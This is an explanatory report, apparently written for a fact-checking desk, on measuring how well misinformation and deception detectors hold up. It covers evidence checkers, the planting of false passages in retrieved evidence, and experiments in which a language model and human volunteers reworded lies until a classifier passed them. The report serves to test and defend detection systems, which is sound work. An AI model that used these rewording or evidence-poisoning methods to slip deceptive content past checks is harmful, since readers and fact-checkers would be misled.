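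Evidence checkers depend less on labels because a reviewer can open the documents and judge them, but flawed labels can still distort their evaluation. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024), which describes one such system, warns that its evaluation results reflect the annotators' bias and that people should use it only under human supervision. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024), which collects 36 datasets of claims and 9 of paragraphs, finds that comparing a generative model's answers with a dataset's labels can lead to invalid conclusions. For example, a model with web access might find newer evidence than the annotators had and have a correct answer marked wrong.

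### RealTiCheck

RealTiCheck is one of the few evidence checkers that professional fact-checkers have helped to test on fresh news. Arya, Yenne and Kumar designed it for claims less than a day old, when evidence is scarce and may still be changing. Homeland Security Newswire's *New AI-powered Tool Aims to Support Professional Fact-Checkers*, which republishes the university's announcement, describes the steps:

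1. The user chooses which news organisations the system may search.
2. A language model writes five questions that challenge the claim.
3. The system retrieves the top ten results for each question.
4. It splits the results into passages and analyses each one for evidence about the claim.
5. It combines the results into a verdict on whether the evidence supports the claim.

For the Eastmere posts, one question might be how many branches the council still runs. Both wordings should lead to some version of that question, so this design should resist rewording better than a wording classifier. According to the university announcement, challenging a claim worked better than the alternatives, but that comparison concerns accuracy on ordinary claims.

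On benchmark datasets, RealTiCheck reached a macro-F1 of 0.81. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for each verdict, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. Restricting the evidence to mainstream news improved macro-F1 by 5.9%, restricting it to relevant documents by 14.7%, and doing both by 19.1%. Arya and colleagues also found that a simple majority vote among the pieces of evidence often did worse than a threshold that the user could adjust.

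They then hired seven professional fact-checkers for a six-day study of 174 claims, all less than 24 hours old, and compared the system's verdicts with the fact-checkers'. The claims were in English from mainstream news sites, and the study used only text. The evidence threshold appears to be the share of the evidence that must support a claim before the system calls it supported.

| Setting | Result for the "supported" verdict |
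| --- | --- |
| 75% evidence threshold | Precision of 0.88 |
| 25% evidence threshold | F1 of 0.83 |
| Claims on which the fact-checkers were unanimous | F1 of 0.87 |

The university announced that the tool agreed with the fact-checkers 87% of the time. That figure seems to be the tool's F1 score of 0.87, which is not a rate of agreement and covers only the claims on which the fact-checkers were unanimous.

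These results are encouraging for a difficult task, but a desk cannot use them as its recall, because they measure how well the system identifies supported claims and the desk wants to find unsupported ones. At the 75% threshold, fact-checkers judged that about 12% of the claims the system called supported were not. The desk would miss those claims if it let everything labelled "supported" pass.

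How serious that is depends on how many claims were unsupported. Suppose the system called 100 of the 174 claims supported and was right about 88. If 54 of the 174 were unsupported, it let 12 of them through and sent 42 to a person, for a recall of 78%. If only 24 were unsupported, the same 12 mistakes would mean a recall of 50%. The precision is 0.88 in both cases. The desk would need to count unsupported claims separately in the kinds of posts it monitors, since mainstream news presumably contains fewer outright fabrications than social media.

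Support is also different from honesty. Deepak Kumar, the senior author, says in the announcement, "We are not saying that the claims are true or false." A true exclusive may have no support for several hours because no other newspaper has the story. But the evidence would support a post that says Eastmere closed a library and omits that it opened a larger one next door, so the desk still needs people to look for missing context.

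### Contaminated evidence

Opponents can also attack an evidence checker by planting false passages among the documents it uses. The claim's wording stays the same, so a test that only rewords claims would not reveal this weakness.

Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, measured the effect of such passages. They used two collections of real claims and web reports: RAWFC, which has three possible verdicts, and LIAR-RAW, which has six. In their system, a retriever selects sentences close in meaning to a claim, and a classifier then chooses a verdict. They added fluent false sentences to the evidence for the training claims. These made up 3.1% of the sentences in RAWFC and 7.4% in LIAR-RAW.

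Those sentences filled as many as 35.2% of the places in the retrieved evidence. In the worst case, F1 fell by 46.9% relative to the clean system. That figure comes from a single training run, but averages over five runs also show a severe loss on LIAR-RAW. The table gives those averages for two retrievers, along with results for GLAD, a filter that Qazi and colleagues developed.

| Collection and retriever | F1, clean | F1, contaminated | F1, contaminated with GLAD | False sentences removed |
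| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAWFC, Nomic | 0.556 | 0.519 | 0.570 | 85% |
| RAWFC, Qwen | 0.574 | 0.533 | 0.563 | 86% |
| LIAR-RAW, Nomic | 0.271 | 0.140 | 0.236 | 72% |
| LIAR-RAW, Qwen | 0.266 | 0.133 | 0.239 | 70% |

On LIAR-RAW, contamination roughly halved the F1, and GLAD recovered 73% to 80% of the loss. On RAWFC, the loss was only about 7%, and GLAD recovered most or all of it. The system's F1 on LIAR-RAW was only about 0.27 even before contamination, so the filtered result there does not show safe performance.

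GLAD works after retrieval. It takes 20 sentences and gives each a suspicion score based on how far its meaning differs from the others and how isolated its vocabulary is. It then keeps the ten least suspicious. GLAD caught 70% to 86% of the false sentences, compared with the roughly 50% that discarding ten at random would catch. On clean evidence, the filter changed F1 by no more than 0.012, less than the normal variation between runs. An operator could therefore leave it on without knowing whether an attack was under way.

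RAGDefender, an older filter, removed only 27% to 38% of the false sentences, although its developers had reported 94% detection accuracy against a cruder attack. On RAWFC with the Nomic retriever, the system performed worse with RAGDefender than with no filter. A fact-checking desk should therefore be wary of a filter whose developers tested it against only one kind of contamination.

The same caution applies to GLAD. One language model wrote all the false sentences, and the simulated opponent did not know about the filter. Qazi and colleagues say the most pressing next step is to test against an opponent who does. They also contaminated only the classifier's training evidence and left the test evidence clean, so the experiment shows how planted text can spoil a model's training. It does not measure the effect of a newly planted page turning up in a live search, which is the more immediate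 worry for a system like RealTiCheck.

GLAD also relies on most of the retrieved evidence being genuine, which may not be the case on the first day of a story. If 15 websites copy a false report about Eastmere and one local reporter phones the council, a filter that removes outliers might discard the reporter's article, the only correct source. Limiting searches to chosen news organisations, as RealTiCheck does, reduces the risk from planted pages, but the desk may lose useful evidence from small local sites. Reviewers should be able to see the sources behind a verdict, including those the filter removed.

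### Combining detectors

Evidence checking takes much more computation than scoring a sentence's wording. With five questions per claim and ten results per question, checking one claim in each of 10,000 daily posts would mean retrieving up to 500,000 results a day. A desk may be tempted to run a wording classifier first and check evidence only for the posts it flags.

That arrangement brings back the weakness that the evidence checker should have avoided. The shares caught at each stage multiply, as they do for the detector and the reviewer. If the classifier flags 80% of deceptive posts and the evidence checker correctly passes 85% of those to a reviewer, together they find 68%. If rewording cuts the classifier's recall to 40%, they find only 34%, even though the rewording has not affected the evidence checker.

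Running the detectors side by side is safer if the desk has the capacity. A post then goes to a person if any detector flags it, so an author has to get past all of them. Reviewers also receive more false alarms, which the desk has to allow for when it sets its thresholds. If the desk has to reduce the number of posts first, it should select them by topic or by how much a claim matters, and test that step against rewording as well.

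| Task | Detector to try first | What rewording can disturb | Other weaknesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding repeats of claims that someone has already checked | Claim matcher with several archives | Whether the right fact-check appears near the top | New claims have no match; a small change in the facts may go unnoticed |
| Checking new factual claims | Evidence checker with chosen sources | The search and the comparison with the evidence | Little evidence in the first hours; planted evidence; true exclusives look unsupported |
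| Screening first-person accounts, such as reviews | Wording classifier trained on that kind of account | Nearly the whole score | Poor results on other kinds of text; dependence on labels |
| Narrowing a very large stream of posts | Topic or check-worthiness model, alongside a claim matcher | Which posts reach the later steps | Later steps cannot recover a post dropped here |
| Finding accurate statements that mislead by omission | A fact-checker, with an evidence checker to collect sources | Which sources the fact-checker sees | Evidence may support every statement in the post |

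## Testing how far rewording lowers detection

Whichever detector the desk chooses, its safety case needs a figure for the detector's recall, r, that still holds when authors reword their posts. Researchers have no standard way to measure this. Liu and colleagues surveyed 38 attacks that alter or invent claims and found no common set of models, measures or limits on how much an attacker may change. The desk therefore has to design its own test and describe it in enough detail for an outsider to judge the result.

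### The procedure

The test has six steps:

1. State who the adversary is, what they want, what they can see of the detector's output and how many attempts they get.
2. Choose deceptive and truthful items that the developers did not use for training.
3. Obtain rewordings of those items from people or software playing the adversary.
4. Ask people who don't know the detector's verdicts whether each rewording kept the original meaning.
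5. Obtain ordinary paraphrases of the same items as a control.
6. Report the results for each class separately, before and after rewording, with confidence intervals. For deceptive items the result is recall, and for truthful items it is the false-positive rate.

An attack success rate means little unless the tester says what the adversary could do. In the experiment by Pfründer and colleagues, a language model got 53.8% of lies past a classifier at its first attempt, and 90.6% when it had up to ten attempts and saw the score after each one. But a test can also give the adversary more information than a real one would have. Someone whose posts pass through a newsroom's queue normally sees no score, and learns at most whether a fact-check appeared some days later. The desk should probably run the test twice, once with an adversary who sees no scores, which is closer to normal conditions, and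 once with an adversary who sees every score, which covers a leak or an opponent who builds a similar detector to practise on.

If the test items were in the detector's training data, it may recognise them, and the test will overstate its recall. Excluding the individual posts isn't always enough, because the training data may contain other posts about the same event. For the rumour test in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023) trained their classifiers on five events and tested them on a sixth, the 2015 attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo. A fact-checking desk can get the same benefit by testing on posts from a later period than the training data.

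Many of the desk's own published fact-checks exist because the detector flagged the post, so recall measured on them will be much too high. Some of the deceptive test items should instead come from readers' reports, other organisations' fact-checks and checks of unflagged posts.

The test should also include deceptive items that the detector missed before rewording, because an attack success rate usually counts only the items that the detector got right at first. If the detector flags a share r of deceptive items, and a share a of those get through after rewording, its new recall is about r × (1 − a). With r = 0.8 and an attack success rate of 50%, the detector catches only about 40% of deceptive items, not half.

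Testing with rewordings from a single source can also mislead. Pfründer and colleagues first tried three open language models, whose rewordings lowered the classifier's confidence in its verdict on deceptive stories by an average of 60, 46 and 35 percentage points. A desk that used only the weakest model would have underestimated the risk. A desk should restrict access to the rewordings that worked, since they would help an author get past the detector.

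A tester who skips the check on meaning can count a correct verdict as a failure. Przybyła and colleagues read 80 altered texts that their automatic measure had rated best and found that 14 had changed substantially in meaning. One changed the year given for the film *Hannah and Her Sisters* from 1986 to 1987, which made a true claim false, so the classifier was right to change its verdict. For news posts, the desk could ask two fact-checkers, working separately, whether they would give both versions the same rating. They should also reject versions that read oddly, because Liu and colleagues count an attack as effective only if the text stays fluent and its correct label doesn't change.

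Ordinary paraphrases serve as a control, showing how much of the drop in detection comes from deliberate evasion. People retell, translate and summarise claims all the time, so a detector that fails on those versions has a problem even if nobody is trying to evade it. *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025) describes the effect of paraphrase on fake-news detectors as still under-explored. The control should get as many attempts as the adversary. Otherwise the desk will attribute to the adversary's skill a drop that ten ordinary paraphrases might have produced by chance.

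Tests need to report results for both deceptive and truthful texts, because a detector can flag most of both. On a collection of written opinions, the classifier that Pfründer and colleagues used flagged 94% of the deceptive texts and 92% of the truthful ones. Small samples also make recall estimates imprecise. If a detector still flags 10 of 20 reworded lies, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 30% to 70%. With 100 of 200, it runs from 43% to 57%.

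### What the language model and the volunteers achieved

Pfründer and colleagues followed nearly all of these steps. They fine-tuned ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, on 4,542 autobiographical stories, some remembered and some invented, and tested it on 505 others. Its AUC was 0.86. They then kept 262 test stories that the classifier had labelled correctly with a confidence of at least 0.8, so each invented story started with a score of 0.8 or more and each true one with 0.2 or less. They left out stories near the middle of the scale because a very small shift in score would change such a story's label.

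Next, 330 people recruited online reworded one story each. Llama 3.3, an open language model from Meta, did the same task 330 times. Both the people and the model had to reverse the classifier's verdict while keeping the meaning, the grammar, a natural style and roughly the original length. They had up to ten attempts and saw the new verdict and confidence after each one.

Pfründer and colleagues excluded 37 volunteers who had failed questions about the task and 52 model runs that had shortened the story too much. Another 349 people rated how realistically each version followed from a short summary of the story, on a scale from 1 to 5. The originals averaged 3.56, the model's versions 3.66 and the volunteers' versions 3.15. After the researchers dropped the 70 lowest-rated human versions, 501 valid sequences remained, 223 by people and 278 by the model.

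This check on meaning is fairly lenient, because a version can make a detail vaguer and still follow from a three-sentence summary. That hardly matters in an account of a family breakfast, but in a news post the detail may be the whole claim, so fact-checkers would have to compare the two versions directly.

| | Unaltered test stories | Reworded by people | Reworded by the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
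| Recall | 83% (78–87%) | 47% (39–56%) | 9% (6–15%) |
| False-positive rate | 27% (22–33%) | 52% (42–62%) | 4% (2–10%) |
| Precision | 77% | 56% | 75% |
| Accuracy | 78% | 48% | 46% |
| AUC | 0.86 (0.83–0.89) | 0.59 (0.51–0.66) | 0.77 (0.71–0.83) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. The AUC intervals come from Pfründer and colleagues. The others are Wilson intervals, which are standard for proportions, calculated from the number of stories in each group (160 invented and 118 true for the model). They are slightly too narrow because some stories appeared in the experiment more than once.

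The model made 90.6% of the lies pass as true, compared with 52.7% for people. It also needed fewer attempts to reach its largest effect on a lie, averaging 2.4 against 4.2 for people. Limiting an author's attempts would therefore give less protection than one might hope.

At the remaining recall of 9%, the imaginary desk's detector would flag 18 of the day's 200 deceptive posts. That recall is if anything too high, because it covers only lies that the classifier had caught with high confidence. On the full test set, the classifier missed 17% of lies before any rewording. If rewording hid the same share of all the lies the classifier flagged, recall on the full set would be about 8%. It could be lower, because the lies flagged less confidently were presumably easier to disguise.

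### One ordinary paraphrase

For the control, Pfründer and colleagues asked the same model to paraphrase the stories once, without mentioning deception or the classifier. This made 35.4% of the lies pass as true. The fair comparison is with the model's first adversarial attempt, which succeeded 53.8% of the time. Trying to mislead the classifier added 18.4 percentage points, and further attempts with feedback added another 36.8.

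The 35.4% may be the most worrying result for a fact-checking desk, because it requires no hostile author. Someone who asked a chatbot to tidy up a false post could get it past the detector without knowing the detector existed. If the same share of all flagged lies got through, a single paraphrase would cut the classifier's recall from 83% to about 54%.

Some of this may be regression to the mean. The experiment started from stories with extreme scores, and an extreme score is partly luck, so any new version would tend to score closer to the middle. Regression remains possible even though true stories chosen the same way hardly moved, with only 0.8% becoming "deceptive" after an ordinary paraphrase. The model's paraphrases also tended to make texts look more truthful, which could have cancelled out the regression among true stories. The desk can avoid the problem by testing all its deceptive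 items, whatever their first score, and comparing recall before and after rewording.

### How AUC stayed at 0.77 while recall collapsed

AUC depends only on how the detector ranks items, while recall depends on which items pass the threshold. The invented scores below change by about the average amounts in the experiment, where the model lowered the scores of lies by 0.58 and raised those of truths by 0.09.

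| | Before rewording | After rewording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores of five lies | 0.96, 0.93, 0.90, 0.87, 0.83 | 0.55, 0.40, 0.30, 0.28, 0.06 |
| Scores of five truths | 0.19, 0.14, 0.10, 0.06, 0.03 | 0.36, 0.27, 0.18, 0.10, 0.05 |
| Recall at a threshold of 0.5 | 100% | 20% |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.76 |

After rewording, four of the five lies score below 0.5, so the detector no longer flags them. The lie still scores higher than the truth in 19 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.76. A threshold of 0.25 would flag four of the lies, along with two of the truths. But to choose that threshold, the desk would have to know that authors were rewording their posts and how far the scores had fallen.

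The real stories also had a perfect AUC at the start, because every lie scored at least 0.8 and every truth at most 0.2. The published figure of 0.86 before rewording comes from the whole test set. Comparing it with 0.77 makes the fall in AUC look much smaller than it was on the stories the model reworded.

Anyone who read only the AUC would also misjudge which attacker was more dangerous. AUC fell further after the volunteers' rewording, to 0.59, but the classifier's recall was still five times as high as after the model's. Accuracy was similar for both, at 48% and 46%. Pfründer and colleagues had expected AUC to fall to 0.5, the level of guessing. It stayed above that, which by itself suggests a somewhat robust classifier, but they point out that the success rates suggest otherwise.

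Reviewers learn how many of the flags were right, so precision is the measure they come closest to seeing in their daily work. In this experiment, precision was 75% after the model's rewording, compared with 77% on the unaltered test stories. Reviewers could have kept finding about three in four flags correct while the classifier missed nine in ten lies.

Paraphrasing has a similar effect on detectors of AI-written text. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) reports that paraphrasing lowered the average score of machine-written documents from 4.56 to −0.50, and that of human-written ones from −0.24 to −1.68. The paraphrased machine text scored lower on average than the original human text, so a threshold chosen on the original documents would probably miss most of it. The AUC fell only from 0.95 to 0.81 because paraphrasing lowered the scores of both classes.

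That AUC measures how well the detector ranks paraphrased documents against each other. A desk's queue will mix reworded lies with unaltered truthful posts, and the detector could rank these much less accurately. Recall and the false-positive rate are easier to apply to the queue, since the desk can calculate recall from the reworded lies and the false-positive rate from its ordinary truthful posts.

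### Making truthful text look deceptive

Some opponents may want the detector to flag more true posts. A candidate's supporters could repost a rival's accurate statement in a form that the detector flags, or a group could fill the queue with true posts that look suspicious to use up reviewers' time.

The volunteers made 52.2% of true stories look deceptive, while the model did so for only 4.2%. Pfründer and colleagues found that the volunteers changed their approach depending on which verdict they wanted, whereas the model's versions looked more truthful whatever the goal. They think the model lacks a usable representation of how deceptive text differs from truthful text, perhaps because its developers trained it to be honest and helpful.

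For now, this means the attack takes a lot of work. The volunteers spent a median of 26 minutes on the whole study, so each successful false flag took very roughly 50 minutes. A reviewer who needs five minutes per flag can clear ten in that time. To double the 2,352 false flags the imaginary desk already gets each day, an opponent would need nearly 2,000 hours of work daily.

The desk shouldn't rely on that for long. One of the other two models lowered the classifier's confidence in true stories by an average of 17 points, compared with 10 for Llama 3.3, and all three had instructions but no examples. If a later model learned to do what the volunteers did, it would be as easy to get true stories flagged as it now is to get lies past the classifier. The test should therefore include true items that an adversary tries to get flagged, and report the success rate for these separately.

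### Earlier tests and what has changed

Researchers knew that deception detectors were fragile well before language models could reword a whole story convincingly. *Evaluating Deception Detection Model Robustness To Linguistic Variation* (Glenski, Ayton and colleagues, 2021) used tweets that news accounts had posted in 2016. In one task, models had to classify about 54,500 tweets as trustworthy news, propaganda or disinformation. In the other, they had to classify 2,500 tweets as clickbait, hoaxes, satire or conspiracy theories. The labels came from each account's reputation, so a true tweet from a propaganda outlet still counted as propaganda.

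Researchers randomly altered a quarter of either the characters or the words in each tweet. On the first task, unprotected models made 33% to 38% more errors, so a model that had misclassified 40 tweets in 100 would now misclassify about 54. On the second task, the increase ranged from zero to 53%, depending on the model and the kind of change.

Glenski and colleagues counted errors made with more than 90% confidence separately, because a fact-checker who receives flags from a model may use its confidence to decide whether to trust them. Among models they had trained on altered words as a protection, 85.7% of the errors on altered words were made with that level of confidence. The models with the best overall performance did not always make the fewest confident errors or the fewest serious ones, such as classifying disinformation as trustworthy news. The researchers warn against relying on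 any single measure, a warning that later results have borne out.

However, their adversary was very weak. It changed tweets at random, without using the model's output to improve the changes, and the study reports no human check that the tweets kept their meaning. The test therefore measured the model's tolerance of noisy text more than its resistance to an author determined to evade detection.

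Przybyła and colleagues addressed much of this with BODEGA, a public benchmark in which most of the attack methods use the classifier's scores to search for changes that alter its verdict. It covers four tasks with about 400 texts each. They tried eight methods on four classifiers, the largest of them a seven-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma language model. For each task, the table gives the results of the method that changed the most verdicts, averaged over the classifiers.

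| Task | Verdicts changed | Queries to the classifier per text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting articles from highly partisan outlets | 90% | 910 |
| Spotting propaganda techniques in a sentence | 84% | 887 |
| Judging a claim against given evidence | 83% | 153 |
| Spotting rumours in a thread of posts | 62% | 860 |

These percentages combine attacks in both directions, so they are not the share of misinformation that got through. Przybyła and colleagues also ran attacks that only tried to make non-credible text pass as credible. These tended to do better than the combined attacks on rumours and propaganda, but did worse on claims with evidence.

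A classifier's accuracy on unaltered text is a poor guide to how well it will withstand rewording. At judging claims against evidence, Gemma had an F1 of 0.97 on unaltered text, compared with 0.94 for the much smaller BERT. But the best attack on Gemma scored 27% higher than the best attack on BERT, on a measure that combines changing the verdict with staying close to the original text. On partisan articles, however, the large Gemma model held up best.

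Przybyła and colleagues themselves raise the main objection to BODEGA, which is that real authors don't get to query a detector hundreds of times and see a score after each attempt. They still advise developers to test every content filter before use, on real data and against current attacks. They also expect a system in which the model prioritises items for human reviewers to be more robust than the model alone, partly because people can notice odd wording. That is reasonable for items that reach a reviewer, but a lie reworded well enough to fool the model doesn't enter the review queue.

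Since then, attacks have become much easier. One of the BODEGA methods rephrased whole texts using only about 12 queries each. It changed 82% of the verdicts on partisan articles, but its versions scored only 0.09 out of 1 for similarity of meaning, so they would have been useless to an author. Three years later, Llama 3.3 also rewrote whole texts in a few attempts, and raters found that its versions fitted the story as well as the originals.

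Newer kinds of detector are also vulnerable to rewording. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) tested general language models that judged news without special training. Under the most damaging style of rewriting, they did significantly worse than guessing, with an accuracy of about 37% in one case. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026), every existing detector in the comparison was vulnerable when a language model changed an article's emotional tone. In *CAMOUFLAGE*, Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues (2025) report an average attack success rate of 46.92% against four systems that check evidence.

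### What a desk has to test again

The 90.6% figure comes from one classifier and one collection of autobiographical stories. Like the related classifiers, this one did badly on other kinds of text, with an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.61 on four other collections before any rewording. If a detector does badly on the desk's own unaltered posts, the desk should reject it without testing it on reworded ones.

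The experiment may overstate the danger to a newsroom because its attackers saw a score after every attempt, which authors normally don't. But it may also understate the danger, because Llama 3.3 is well behind the strongest models of 2026 and the attackers had to start from the stories the classifier was surest about. For an author without feedback, the first-attempt rate of 53.8% is probably a better guide than 90.6%, though even on the first attempt the model knew the classifier's verdict on the original. Neither figure replaces a test of the desk's own detector.

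The desk has to retest several things:

- **Its own mix of posts.** The stories ran to about 500 characters, and many posts are shorter. A short claim leaves an author less room for rewording without changing the meaning, but it also gives the detector less to work with. Each language needs its own results.
- **Its own threshold.** In the experiment, a lie got through when its score fell below 0.5. With a threshold of 0.6, lies that ended up between 0.5 and 0.6 would have got through as well.
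- **The whole route to a reviewer.** The reworded posts should also go through any step that comes before the detector. Whether rewording also misleads the reviewers requires a separate test with people.
- **New versions.** The desk should repeat the test whenever its developers retrain the detector, and when a clearly stronger language model becomes widely available. The safety case should give the date of the last test and name the models that did the rewording.

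The desk also needs to test enough deceptive items to support the figure it claims. Suppose it claims in the safety case that the detector flags at least 78% of deceptive items, including reworded ones. If the detector flags 85 of 100 in the test, the 95% interval is about 77% to 91%, so the true recall could be below the target. If it flags 170 of 200, the interval is 79% to 89%, which just supports the claim, but only for an adversary with the same tools, feedback and number of attempts as the one in the test.

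## Setting thresholds and deciding what goes to a person

Recall depends on the threshold, so the desk has to choose a threshold before it can quote a recall figure in a safety case. The usual way to choose one is to weigh the harm of missing a deceptive post against the time lost to a needless review.

### The cost rule

Suppose a post has a probability p of being deceptive. If the desk flags it, there is a chance of 1 − p that the review is needless, which costs C_fp. If the desk lets it pass, there is a chance of p that it misses a deceptive post, which costs C_fn. The desk should flag the post if letting it pass has the higher expected cost:

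**p × C_fn > (1 − p) × C_fp**

Solving for p gives the threshold:

**p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)**

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this argument to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless review, the threshold for sending a post to a reviewer is 1/21, or about 4.8%. Reviewers will then see many posts that are more than 90% likely to be truthful. That is reasonable if a review takes five minutes and a missed post could mislead thousands of readers.

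When weighing a miss, the desk should count only the harm that a review would have prevented. If reviewers recognise 90% of the deceptive posts they see, the ratio of 20 falls to 18 and the threshold rises to 5.3%. Editors will rarely agree on an exact ratio, so the desk should try several. The threshold is 9.1% at a ratio of 10 and 2.4% at a ratio of 40.

Developers can also train the model to account for how serious each type of error is, but they then have to retrain it whenever that assessment changes, as *Misaligned by Design* (2025) points out about one such method. A desk that considers misses more serious in the month before an election can lower its threshold without retraining the model.

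### When reviewers cannot read every flag

The cost rule does not account for how many reviewers the desk has. The table divides the imaginary desk's 10,000 daily posts among the score bands, in the same proportions within each class as in the 100-item batch used to introduce the basic measures.

| Score | Deceptive posts | Truthful posts | Share deceptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 80 | 245 | 24.6% |
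| 0.6 to 0.8 | 60 | 735 | 7.5% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 30 | 1,470 | 2.0% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 20 | 2,940 | 0.7% |
| 0 to 0.2 | 10 | 4,410 | 0.2% |

With a threshold of 4.8%, the desk should read the top two bands. They contain 1,120 posts, 140 of them deceptive, and take about 93 hours to read. If the desk has time for only 500 posts, it should start with the highest scores, reading all of the top band and 175 posts from the next. It would then see about 93 deceptive posts, and the detector's effective recall would fall from 70% to 47%.

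The desk now uses the score to rank posts, and the threshold is effectively the score at which reviewers stop reading. About one in 13 of the posts just below that point is deceptive. By leaving them unread, the desk treats missing a deceptive post as no worse than about 12 needless reviews, even if its editor approved a different ratio. The safety case should state this implied ratio. The one-in-13 rate also helps show the value of more staff, since one more reviewer reading 96 posts a day would see about seven more deceptive ones.

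In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem on Twitter. Native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022, and on average 0.29% were hateful. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall, but the classifiers still ranked about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2%. A moderator reading those top-ranked tweets would see very roughly one hateful tweet in 22.

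The researchers then simulated a queue that ranked tweets by score and early engagement. With the number of moderators the company had reported, review prevented only 24.5% of exposure to hate, averaged over six languages. Preventing 80% of it in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue, so the researchers blame the shortfall more on staffing than on technology. This is only partly reassuring for a fact-checking desk, because more reviewers help if deceptive posts rank near the top, but rewording moves those posts down.

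### Correcting a score for how common deception is

In the table, only a quarter of the posts scoring above 0.8 are deceptive. The detector may still be well calibrated for the data its developers used. Developers often train on sets in which half the examples are deceptive, while only 2% of the desk's posts are.

The correction is easiest to calculate with odds, the probability that a post is deceptive divided by the probability that it is truthful. A score of 0.90 means odds of 0.90/0.10, or 9. On balanced data the odds before reading a post are 1, but on the desk's posts they are 0.02/0.98. The corrected odds are therefore 9 × 0.02/0.98, or about 0.18, which is a probability of 15.5%.

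| Score from a model trained on balanced data | Probability when 2% of posts are deceptive |
| --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 2.0% |
| 0.71 | 4.8% |
| 0.80 | 7.5% |
| 0.90 | 15.5% |
| 0.98 | 50% |

A desk that wants a threshold of 4.8% should therefore flag posts with an uncorrected score above 0.71. If it flagged everything above 0.048, it would send most of the day's posts to reviewers. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives an equivalent formula that moves the threshold instead of correcting the scores.

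The correction depends on a good estimate of how common deception is. If the true share of deceptive posts were 1%, a score of 0.90 would mean an 8.3% chance of deception, and if it were 4%, a 27% chance. The desk can't estimate this share from flagged posts alone, so it also needs to check a random sample of unflagged posts. For a single detector, the correction doesn't change the order of the queue, but it matters when the desk compares scores from two detectors, weighs probability against harm, or decides whether to hire another reviewer.

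The original scores must also be calibrated. According to *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026), thresholds based on costs cannot guarantee error rates if the model is overconfident. The desk can check calibration by having people label posts with similar corrected scores. Of 1,000 posts scored at about 5%, roughly 50 should be deceptive. Even a sample that large leaves a 95% interval of about 3.8% to 6.5%. If the scores are poorly calibrated, the desk can try every possible threshold on a labelled sample of its own posts and choose the one with the lowest total cost. It needs a similar method for RealTiCheck's evidence threshold because a share of supporting evidence is not a probability.

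### Sending uncertain posts to people

Some organisations let software act on clear cases and send only the doubtful ones to people. With a review band of 40% to 60%, for example, the software passes everything scored below 40%, labels everything above 60% as deceptive, and sends the rest for review.

The right review band, like the right threshold, depends on costs. If a review costs 1 and either kind of automatic error costs 20, software should decide alone only when its chance of error is below 1/20, so people should review every item with a probability of deception from 5% to 95%. A band of 40% to 60% makes sense only if an error costs 2.5 times as much as a review, which would be a strange valuation for a desk that considers a miss 20 times as costly.

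In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested this kind of deferral on toxic comments. They trained models on Wikipedia discussions and also tested them on a million comments from news sites, about 2.5% of them toxic. They compared a review queue that put the comments with the highest scores first with one that put those scoring closest to 0.5 first. Software handled the comments that moderators didn't read.

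The study measured efficiency as the share of reviewed comments that the model would otherwise have got wrong. Efficiency rose by more than 30 percentage points when moderators reviewed uncertain comments first, but the whole system's AUC rose by only about 0.01. When moderators had time for more comments, reviewing the highest-scoring ones first eventually became more efficient. This happened sooner on the news comments, where toxicity was rarer.

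The result transfers poorly to a fact-checking desk. In the experiment, software could remove a comment that scored 0.95, but at the desk nothing happens to a post until a person has read it, so an uncertain-first queue could leave the most suspicious posts unread. Kivlichan and colleagues suggest mixing high-scoring and uncertain items where a moderator must approve removals, which is closer to the desk's situation. They also assumed that moderators never make mistakes. If scores are corrected and deception is rare, the choice between putting uncertain or high-scoring posts first matters less, because few posts have a probability of deception above 50%, and below that level the most uncertain posts are also the highest-scoring ones.

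Another approach, called learning to defer, accounts for the reviewers' abilities. The survey *AI, Meet Human* (2024) describes how developers compare reviewers' past decisions with the correct labels. They then train a rule that minimises the total errors made by the model and the reviewers on the items each handles. Such a rule might send medical claims to reviewers and leave football scores to the model. Training it requires correct labels from a source other than those reviewers, which a small desk may struggle to obtain.

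*Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) studies a setting in which the model selects what moderators review, and their decisions then become its training data. If reworded lies never reach a reviewer, they never become training examples, so retraining on past reviews would not teach the model to catch them.

### Conformal methods and their guarantee

Conformal methods set a threshold with a mathematical guarantee attached. *Reliably Bounding False Positives* (2025) uses one to limit how often a detector mistakes human writing for machine writing. A desk could use the same idea to limit how many deceptive posts it misses:

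1. Collect 99 deceptive posts that the developers did not use for training, and score them.
2. Decide what share the detector may miss, say 10%.
3. Put the scores in order and set the threshold at the tenth lowest. Flag every post that scores at least that much.

A new deceptive post brings the number of scores to 100. If its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, it has a 10% chance of being among the ten lowest and so falling below the threshold. This holds however accurate the detector is.

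Exchangeability is the condition that makes all places equally likely. It holds, for example, if the old and new posts are independent random draws from the same source. *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management* (2025) gives a proof for this case. Even then, the 10% is an average over many possible sets of 99 posts. With any one set, the true miss rate could easily be 5% or 15%.

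A guarantee doesn't improve the detector. On the imaginary desk's posts, a miss rate of 10% requires a threshold of about 0.3, which sends about 4,100 posts a day to reviewers. The desk also has to calibrate separately on deceptive posts, because a system could meet a guarantee of 95% accuracy over all posts without flagging anything.

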